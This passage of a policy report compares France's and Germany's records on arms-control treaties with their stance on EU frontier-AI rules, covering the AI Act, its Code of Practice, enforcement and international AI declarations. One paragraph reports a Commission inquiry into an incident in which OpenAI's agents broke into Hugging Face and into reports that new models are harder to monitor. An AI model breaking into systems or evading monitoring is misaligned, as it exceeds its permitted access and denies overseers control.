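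The Arms Trade Treaty obliges governments to assess the risks of an export before they approve it. EU members already had to do this, so joining was easy for them. Governments that have accepted this duty control much of the trade. According to the Arms Trade Treaty (2026) status figures, 33 of the 50 largest exporters are parties.

The nuclear ban treaty is the only one in the table that France and Germany refused to join, and neither took part in the negotiations. France would have had to dismantle the weapons it considers the ultimate guarantee of its security. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, but under NATO's sharing arrangements its aircraft could carry American nuclear bombs in a war. Germany attended two meetings of the treaty's parties as an observer, in 2022 and 2023, without intending to join.

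### Non-binding agreements

There is no standard list of non-binding arms agreements, so this part of the comparison is more selective. The five below concern missiles, space, explosive weapons and military AI, and none provides for inspections. Others would qualify, such as France and Germany's 2022 pledges not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

| Text | France and Germany | The EU and its members | What it asks of governments | United States, Russia and China |
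|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, 2002 | Both joined at the start | The EU pays for work to promote it | Advance notice of missile and space launches | The United States and Russia joined, China did not |
| EU code of conduct for outer space, 2008 to 2015 | Both backed it | The EU wrote it | Care to avoid debris and damage to satellites | Never adopted. Russia and China objected to how the EU was negotiating it |
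| Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, 2022 | Both endorsed it | Most members endorsed it | Military policies to limit civilian harm | Only the United States endorsed it |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Both endorsed it | Most members endorsed it | Legal reviews, testing, training and oversight | Only the United States endorsed it |
| Texts of the REAIM summits on military AI, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Both backed all three | Members decided individually | General principles and good practice | The United States backed the first two, China only the first, Russia none |

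France and Germany supported all five, so these cases are little evidence of what the two would refuse. The failures were due to opposition from other states. In July 2015 the EU invited governments to New York to negotiate its space code. The code was voluntary, but it still failed after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, among others, insisted that any such talks needed a UN mandate.

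In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted the declaration on explosive weapons to restate existing law. The final text goes a little further. Governments promise to restrict or refrain from using these weapons in towns, "as appropriate", when they expect harm to civilians. An army can interpret "as appropriate" loosely, but France accepted wording that it had not proposed.

Support for the texts issued at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits has shrunk. About 60 countries backed each of the texts from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 backed its text. France and Germany stayed in the process after the United States and China had dropped out, although staying required little of them.

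### France and the cluster-munition ban

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives, some of which fail to detonate at first and later kill civilians. At the end of 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited interested governments to meet in Oslo the following February. The French foreign ministry's *Eliminating cluster munitions* counts France among the 46 states that launched the process there. A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru led the talks, according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy. France, Germany and the United Kingdom took part as users or producers of the weapons.

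The governments in Oslo wanted a treaty by the end of 2008 against cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open whether some cluster munitions were acceptable, and France still worked for a weaker result elsewhere. In Assemblée nationale records, a deputy complained that the government still preferred to discuss the subject in the CCW, although 76 states had by then joined the Oslo talks. The deputy also criticised France for trying to make the munitions more reliable, arguing that no improvement could guarantee that every one would explode. Before the final round of talks opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008, another deputy, Manuel Aeschlimann, asked the government in *Question écrite n° 23538* to state its position and said that France should play a leading part.

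The Dublin talks began badly, but on the fifth day France announced that it was immediately withdrawing more than 90 percent of its cluster munitions from service. The delegates adopted the treaty a week later. France ratified it on 25 September 2009 and finished destroying its stocks in July 2016, except for some it kept for training, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *France* (2020).

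France was mostly giving up weapons it no longer used. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* dates France's last use of cluster munitions to 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait, and its last production or export of them to 2002.

The treaty's definition also excluded newer weapons. It does not cover a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. France could therefore keep its Bonus artillery shell, and Germany could keep its SMArt 155. Each shell releases two submunitions that use their own sensors to search for an armoured vehicle. These shells arguably fit the Geneva experts' later description of an autonomous weapon.

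Two other limits on the ban mattered to France. Parties may take part in joint operations with states that still use cluster munitions. NATO members needed this provision because the United States had not joined the treaty. The treaty also does not mention investment in companies that make the weapons. The Monitor reports that in 2010 the French government resisted a specific ban on such investment because it might endanger industrial partnerships and jobs.

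France still accepted a treaty it had not wanted at first, negotiated in a forum it had not chosen, with no inspections and without any of the three largest military powers. This took 15 months. The core group had started negotiations without waiting for France, so by May 2008 France had to decide on a text that was close to adoption. No group of states has yet put France in that position over autonomous weapons.

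### The arms-export code

The table leaves out the EU's rules on arms exports because only EU members could adopt them, but they are a good example of a non-binding text that became law. The code of conduct that ministers adopted in June 1998 listed reasons for refusing an export licence, such as the risk that the buyer would use the weapons for internal repression. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), the code drew on criteria that EU leaders had agreed in 1991 and 1992.

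Officials had a binding version of the EU's code on arms exports ready on 30 June 2005. Its adoption would depend on progress in ministers' talks about the EU embargo on arms sales to China, according to Agence Europe's *Towards common rules on arms exports* (2005). EU leaders had imposed the embargo in 1989, and France wanted to end it. The US Congressional Research Service reports that Britain thought a somewhat stronger code, even without legal force, would still be a solid safeguard against worrying exports to China.

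The binding text then went unadopted for more than three years. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the EU code of conduct on arms exports* complained that nobody had officially explained the delay, but said it was evidently linked to some governments' wish to lift the embargo. Martinot's *1998-2008, 10th anniversary for the European Code of Conduct on arms exports* (2008) still found the EU reluctant to make the code binding.

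Six months later, on 8 December 2008, ministers adopted it as a Common Position. Agence Europe's *EU adopts common rules on arms exports and military equipment* (2008) reports that this was possible because France lifted a veto it had used for several years. France held the Council's rotating presidency at the time. Germany's Foreign Office, by contrast, said that it had actively supported making the code binding, in a statement republished as Defense Mirror's *Federal Foreign Office Welcomes Tougher Controls on European Arms Exports* (2008).

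The new legal status changed less than some people expected. Each government still decided on its own licences. Agence Europe had predicted automatic bans on exports to countries at war or with poor human rights records, and Angelika Beer, a German Green in the European Parliament, had thought the rules would stop a sale of German submarines to Pakistan. About a year later, Moreau (2010), in *From a Code of Conduct to a European Common Position*, found that governments were still approving exports that seemed to go against the spirit of the text, apparently for economic or industrial reasons.

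The history of the code gives some support to the argument that a declaration can prepare the way for binding law. Governments had applied the criteria for ten years before they made them obligatory, so they knew roughly what they were accepting. But making a declaration binding can take a long time, even among 27 governments that cooperate closely, and a dispute about something else can delay it. France and Germany proposed a declaration on autonomous weapons in 2017, but the CCW did not adopt one, so there was no declaration that could later become binding.

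### The withdrawals

Lithuania signed the cluster-munition convention on the day it opened for signature, although it had never made, stored or used the weapons. It wrote in its withdrawal notification, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), that it had hoped to set an example for its region, but that one country had stayed out, invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there. Lithuania now wanted every available means of defence, including newer cluster munitions that destroy themselves if they fail. It left on 6 March 2025. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025) describes this as the first time a state had left a multilateral treaty banning a whole class of weapons.

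Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine convention, according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. Finland's prime minister made the same recommendation in April. The dates below come from *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

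| Country | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five pointed to Russia. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said his country must not accept "unilateral restrictions on armaments that the adversary does not observe", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). In a statement to the remaining parties, Estonia (2025) noted that Russia did not belong to the convention and was using mines extensively in Ukraine.

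But Russia had not belonged to it when the five joined either, so they had accepted a one-sided limit for between 12 and 22 years. They left because they had come to think a war was more likely, and therefore expected the mines to be more useful.

The convention's exit clause affected the timing. It requires only six months' notice, half as much as the CCW, but like the CCW, it keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, a paper for an Estonian defence institute, argue that the five left while they could still do so lawfully. They had seen that Ukraine could not withdraw and in July 2025 announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other parties declared that the treaty did not allow this. The clause was supposed to keep states from abandoning the ban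 when they were most tempted to use mines, but it also gave governments that feared an invasion a reason to leave early.

Sources disagree about how much the mines would help. Delval and Rogers partly credit dense minefields for the effectiveness of the Russian defensive line, more than 800 kilometres long, that helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Their discussion includes anti-vehicle mines, which the convention never banned. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says that nobody presented data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026). The governments evidently thought that the mines would help, or that withdrawing from the convention would itself help to deter Russia.

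Not all of the withdrawing states were in a hurry to acquire mines. Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no current plans to use them. But Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned purchase is too large for its withdrawal to have been only a signal.

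Other governments imposed few consequences on the states that left. By December 2025 at least 22 parties had voiced concern, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). At their meeting that month the parties expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback, but New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, thought this response too weak. The convention had 162 parties in November 2026, including France and Germany. Lebanon had joined that year despite the conflict on its territory.

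A border with Russia was not enough to make a country leave the landmine ban, since Norway has one and remains a party. Norway is a founding member of the treaty and has a much shorter border with Russia than Finland does, so either its attachment to the treaty or a lower sense of danger could explain why it stayed.

### What separates acceptance from refusal

France and Germany joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires close inspection, and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which require almost no inspection. The strictness of inspection is therefore a poor guide to which limits European states will accept. A treaty can work reasonably well without inspectors when the weapons matter little. Parties to the landmine convention have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), although Greece still holds stocks in breach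 of its obligations.

A weapon's military value explains these decisions better than whether rivals are bound. France and Germany joined both of those bans without the United States, Russia or China, so whether rivals are bound is not decisive on its own either. The two governments refused only the treaty that would have taken away a weapon central to their defence plans, and the five neighbours of Russia left the landmine convention when they came to value mines more highly.

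Rivals seem to matter when the limit is expensive. Combining the two conditions gives a fairly neat pattern:

| | Main rivals bound | Main rivals not bound |
|---|---|---|
| Low military cost | France and Germany accepted the ban on blinding lasers | France and Germany accepted the landmine and cluster-munition bans |
| High military cost | West Germany gave up the option of nuclear weapons | France and Germany refused the nuclear ban, and five states left the landmine convention |

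The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a useful check on this pattern because, as a regional treaty, it played no part in producing it. The treaty limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and the parties destroyed tens of thousands of them under inspection. France and Germany accepted these demanding limits when the Soviet Union did too. When Russia withdrew in November 2023, NATO's members responded by suspending the treaty.

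The test ban fits this pattern less well. France gave up something of value even though the treaty was not in force and some other nuclear powers had not ratified it. Perhaps France lost little because it had already completed its final tests, but we could explain away any awkward case this way. To avoid judging a weapon worthless simply because a government gave it up, we need evidence from before the decision. That evidence is weaker for the test ban than for cluster munitions, which France last used in 1991, or anti-personnel mines, which Germany renounced in 1996, before the landmine convention existed.

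Alliance politics could explain some of the same cases. Germany refused the nuclear ban at least as much because of NATO as because of the bombs' military value, and the three EU members that joined the ban, Austria, Ireland and Malta, are all outside the alliance. The cluster-munition convention allowed joint operations with American forces, which made it easier for NATO members to accept. France and Germany have only one refusal between them, so their records vary too little to tell these explanations apart.

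The cases also influenced one another. Campaigners and sympathetic governments modelled the cluster-munition talks on those for landmines, and later used a similar approach for the nuclear ban. EU members found the Arms Trade Treaty easy to accept because they had already made their own export code legally binding. Four of the five governments that left the landmine convention announced their intention together, and all five fear Russia, so counting them as five independent cases would be misleading.

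A sense of safety could also explain European governments' willingness to disarm, about as well as the low value of the particular weapons. Apart from West Germany's decision in 1975, every acceptance in the table of treaties came between 1992 and April 2014, just after Russia annexed Crimea. For most of that period, European governments felt safer than they did before or afterwards. Since 2014, only one new treaty, the nuclear ban, has met the selection rule, and most of these governments rejected it.

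The table also includes only completed treaties. A government with strong objections can often block a treaty or obtain an exception before deciding whether to join. France and Germany obtained such an exception for their artillery shells. The share of these treaties that governments accepted therefore overstates how often they were willing to be bound. The table counts no refusals of a protocol on autonomous weapons, because no such protocol has yet been opened for signature.

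## Has Europe accepted binding rules on frontier AI at home?

In November 2023 France and Germany again asked for a code of conduct where others wanted binding rules, this time for foundation models, the large AI models such as GPT-4 on which companies build chatbots and other products. Italy joined them, and the three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters story in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The EU instead wrote duties for these models into its AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break them.

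### The paper of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use, so software that screens job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. That scheme did not suit a model that could do both. By autumn 2023 Parliament wanted rules for the models themselves. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a stricter tier for "high-impact" models, with adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

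France, Germany and Italy circulated their reply on 18 November. They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie there rather than in the technology itself, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports. Under their proposal, developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The three governments also objected to "untested norms", as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) puts it, and offered self-regulation for an interim period. They thought technical standards could later help the rules keep up with the technology, according to Euractiv (2023).

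The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that under "mandatory self-regulation", companies would choose whether to sign the code but would be bound by it once they had. The EU would introduce sanctions only after systematic breaches and an assessment of what had gone wrong. The hostile Verfassungsblog post objects that a rule can't be mandatory if nobody can enforce it. This is slightly unfair, since the proposal left room for sanctions later, but a company could have ignored the code for some time without legal penalty.

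Verfassungsblog attributes the paper to pressure from two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. American companies wanted much the same thing. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that large technology companies lobbied to avoid or minimise rules for foundation models and had disproportionate access to officials that year.

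The timing supports the domestic-industry explanation, at least for France. In May 2022, when France chaired the Council, it drafted requirements for general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Mistral was founded in April 2023. Seven months later France wanted the requirements for models removed from the law, a change that Agence Europe called a U-turn. But ChatGPT had also appeared since the 2022 draft, and the government might have concluded in good faith that the draft no longer fitted the technology.

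The paper closely resembles the one that France and Germany submitted in Geneva in 2017. In both, they proposed a code of conduct, more transparency and an expert body, and argued that it was too early for binding rules. In Geneva, the two governments could say that Russia or the United States would block anything stronger. But no government outside the EU had a vote on the AI Act, so the wish to secure rival powers' agreement cannot explain why they preferred a code of conduct in 2023.

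### From the paper to the law

A Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Three days before the paper, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said that leaving the rules to later implementing acts might end the deadlock, though he did not want that. On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models would be a historic failure.

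The three governments were in a strong position, though a weaker one than an objector has in the CCW. Blocking an EU law in the Council takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population but were one country short. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 members approved it, including those of the three governments, which had opposed statutory rules ten weeks earlier.

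| What the three governments asked for | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| No duties for foundation models in the law itself | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those that pose a "systemic risk" |
| Codes of conduct that companies choose to sign | A voluntary code that companies can use to show that they are meeting their legal duties |
| Data sheets about each model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content |
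| No sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches | No fines in the first year, and after that fines even for a first breach |
| A European body that draws up guidelines | An AI Office inside the Commission, which also enforces the rules |

The law did not take the legal form France and Germany wanted, but it kept some of their design. It sets broad duties, leaves much of the detail to a code, and gave companies a year before they could be fined.

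### When a model poses a systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's legal term for frontier AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

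Take an imaginary company in Paris that plans a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and wants to train it on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

The model would cross the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Since the company chose both numbers in advance, it arguably has to notify the Commission before training begins.

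The company can then contest the classification under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines by trying to show that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk despite the computation used (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the company had stopped training at 8 trillion tokens, it would have used 9.6 × 10^24 operations and avoided the presumption, though the Commission could still have designated the model.

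The 10^25 threshold determines which duties apply to the company, but these rules do not require it to stop training when it reaches that number, as a capability limit would. The Commission can revise the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Once a model qualifies, its provider has four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. These duties also apply to models published under an open licence.

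Three of the four requirements are clearly procedural. The fourth, mitigation, also requires action, because a provider that tests its model thoroughly and then does nothing about a serious risk has broken the law. But the article sets no maximum level of risk for a model.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting companies and others, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

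A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Because the code is a voluntary means of meeting binding duties, it would be misleading to count it as an example of Europe relying on voluntary commitments.

The safety chapter comes closest to a limit on capabilities. Signatories commit to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. But each company sets its own criteria. In an open letter to EU leaders, three European policy organisations complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

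### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for a small developer than for Google. The Commission can also fine a company solely for refusing a request for information.

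The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the second kind, whereas Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, answered questions about safety and security. The requests and answers do not establish that any company broke the law.

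In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter urged the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

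It is less certain that the Commission has the means to use its enforcement powers. Days before those powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and hire independent evaluators. These resources are still much greater than the CCW's.

### Could market restriction work as a capability limit?

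The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict access to a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine.

The power could work as a limit. Suppose the AI Office tests a new model and finds that it gives usable help with attacks on power grids, and that the provider's safeguards fail within hours. The Commission asks for better safeguards. The provider has none, so the Commission requests withdrawal. European customers lose the model because of what it can do, and other developers learn that a model with the same ability would probably be withdrawn too. Two or three such cases would create something close to an unwritten threshold.

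The law does not rule this out, but was not designed for it. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows, a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) presents market restriction as a way to enforce the provider's obligations. A provider that has tested its model, reported incidents and taken reasonable precautions could argue that it has met those obligations, even if the model remains dangerous. The Commission would answer that the provider has not met its duty to mitigate systemic risk while the danger persists.

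The procedure also favours a settlement. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. So most cases that began with a threat of withdrawal would probably end with the provider adding safeguards.

Even a firm decision would come late and cover only Europe. The Act does not cover research and development before release, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, although a provider that releases a model must also address risks from its development. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, release includes internal use for work that is essential to a service for others. A developer that trains a model in California and uses it only for its own research there would still have nothing to withdraw from the EU market. The power to withdraw models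 from that market could keep a dangerous one from European users without affecting whether anyone builds it.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen came closer to talking about limits in September 2026, when she called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring leading American developers together to discuss the risks. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that Brussels still had no "clear red lines" and no answer to what it would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Soares and Jahangir (2026) quote both in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*.

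The EU bans some AI outright, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Fines for violations reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). So European governments don't object in principle to prohibiting AI systems. But these bans cover particular harmful uses that few governments would defend, and they don't limit how capable a model a company can train.

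### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Commission's original draft exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). A compromise text drafted while Slovenia chaired the Council added national security.

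France defended the exclusion of security and defence more strongly than anyone else on record. At a meeting of ambassadors on 18 November 2022, its representative said the exclusion had to be maintained "at all costs", according to minutes obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the position member states reached that day contained the exemptions. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later expressed support for the French position; Germany is not listed among them.

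France probably had the most influence on the national-security part, where it wanted to exempt every authority, not only the armed forces. The final exemption applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which limited such exceptions to purely governmental activity.

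The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a system that serves both an intelligence agency and the ordinary police must still comply. A targeting system built only for an army would be exempt, but a frontier model that a company sells to the public would remain subject to the rules for general-purpose models even if an army also used it.

Recital 24 of the Act explains leaving such systems out by calling public international law the "more appropriate" legal framework for military and defence uses (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). In effect, the recital refers new rules on autonomous weapons to negotiations like those in Geneva, where France and Germany were willing to leave the legal status of the result open.

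### What the 2026 delays changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or policing, to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

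The Omnibus left the rules for frontier models largely unchanged. The duties of general-purpose model providers still applied from August 2025, and the fines from August 2026. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks the Omnibus's changes, shows no amendment to the systemic-risk threshold or to the power to restrict a model. Companies that build on frontier models got more time. A recruitment tool based on one will not have to meet the high-risk requirements until the end of 2027, and providers of generative systems already on the market in August 2026 had four more months to start marking their output as artificial.

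Campaigners saw the Omnibus as a retreat, and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory accused the Commission of teaming up with the technology industry to deregulate. The Omnibus does show that European legislators will ease binding AI rules when compliance becomes difficult, which they could not do so easily with a treaty. They left the frontier rules alone, which is mildly encouraging, but the Omnibus took effect six days before the Commission could enforce those rules, so legislators had not yet faced complaints about fines.

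### Does the Act refute a European preference for soft commitments?

The AI Act shows that European institutions do not avoid binding rules wherever they can. The EU could have settled for a code of conduct, which its three most populous members and much of the industry supported, but it chose a law with fines. France and Germany then approved that law.

It is less clear what the Act shows about France and Germany themselves. Both asked for the softer option, as they had in 2017. They lost because Parliament had to agree and they could not veto the law on their own. Their later approval is some evidence that they accept binding rules, since with one more ally they could have held out. But a government may vote for a compromise it would never have proposed, especially when the alternative is to lose a law it otherwise wants.

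The usual reply is that the EU found it easy to regulate frontier AI because most of it is built elsewhere. Four of the five signatories named above are American. After von der Leyen's speech, sceptics in the European Parliament noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. If she is right, strict rules for frontier developers do Europe fairly little harm.

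This reply is partly right, but the 2023 dispute counts against its stronger versions. If France and Germany had expected the rules to burden only foreign companies, they would have had little reason to resist them. They did so while companies in both countries hoped to compete at the frontier, and the law they eventually accepted applies to Mistral as well as OpenAI. Europeans would also lose out if an American developer released its best model everywhere except in the EU.

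The EU has not used the Act to hold back a European developer that was ahead of its rivals, and the Commission has not had to decide whether to take such a developer's model off the market. The military exclusion is the nearest thing to a test of what governments accept when restrictions would apply to them, and France wanted the Act to place no restrictions on military uses of AI.

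## What international commitments on frontier AI have France, Germany and the EU backed?

The EU has signed one treaty on artificial intelligence, which governments drafted to protect human rights, without frontier models in mind. The other international AI commitments that France, Germany and the EU have made are non-binding declarations. Two of these appeared seven weeks apart in autumn 2026. Germany was among the first signatories of one and France launched the other, but neither country was among the first to sign both.

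### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, calls the convention the first legally binding treaty of its kind and one of the first cases in which the United States and the EU formally aligned on AI regulation. It adds that one could also see the convention as a set of minimum standards with few obligations.

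The parties promise to keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must have a way to complain if a system has seriously affected their rights. Governments must also have a procedure for assessing and reducing risks, which includes testing systems before first use where appropriate. Each party must consider whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights that it should suspend or ban them. This last duty comes closest to a limit, but a government can fulfil it by considering the question and deciding against a ban.

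Suppose a city uses a chatbot based on a frontier model to decide who receives housing benefit. If the country has ratified the convention, a rejected applicant should be able to learn enough about the system to challenge the result. The duties of the company that trained the model are much less certain. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but for all other companies each government can either apply the convention's duties or take other measures that serve the same purpose. Two countries can therefore both comply while one regulates frontier developers closely and the other does little.

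The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. Training a frontier model is mostly research and development of this kind, so the convention leaves out most of what a capability limit would regulate.

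The European Commission signed the convention for the EU on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. France and Germany did not sign separately, because the EU treats the subject as its own responsibility now that the AI Act covers it. To be bound by the convention, the EU also needed the European Parliament's consent and a decision by the Council to ratify. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025 and planned to apply the convention's duties to private companies through the AI Act.

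The EU gave up very little by signing the convention, because its own law had entered into force a month earlier and was stricter in most respects. The convention would make it somewhat harder for the EU to weaken that law later, but a party can leave on about three months' notice, compared with a year for the CCW.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The declarations dealt more directly with frontier AI than the treaty did. At Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 November 2023, France, Germany and the EU joined the United States and China in warning that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. Seventeen days later, France and Germany circulated their joint paper with Italry, which opposed statutory duties for such models in the AI Act. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can believe a danger exists and still think companies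 will manage it. But signing the warning evidently did not commit either government to regulating the models.

In May 2024, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including France and Germany, met in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also committed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to discuss proposals before the next summit, which France would host.

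That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and its final statement contained no thresholds. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, lists priorities such as the public interest, sustainable development and narrower digital divides. *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, from the Lithuanian broadcaster tv3.lt, counts 61 signatories, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. France, Germany, China and India signed. The EU signed too, while the United States and Britain refused, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025), a German news agency report in a Macedonian outlet. Britain said the text was too vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

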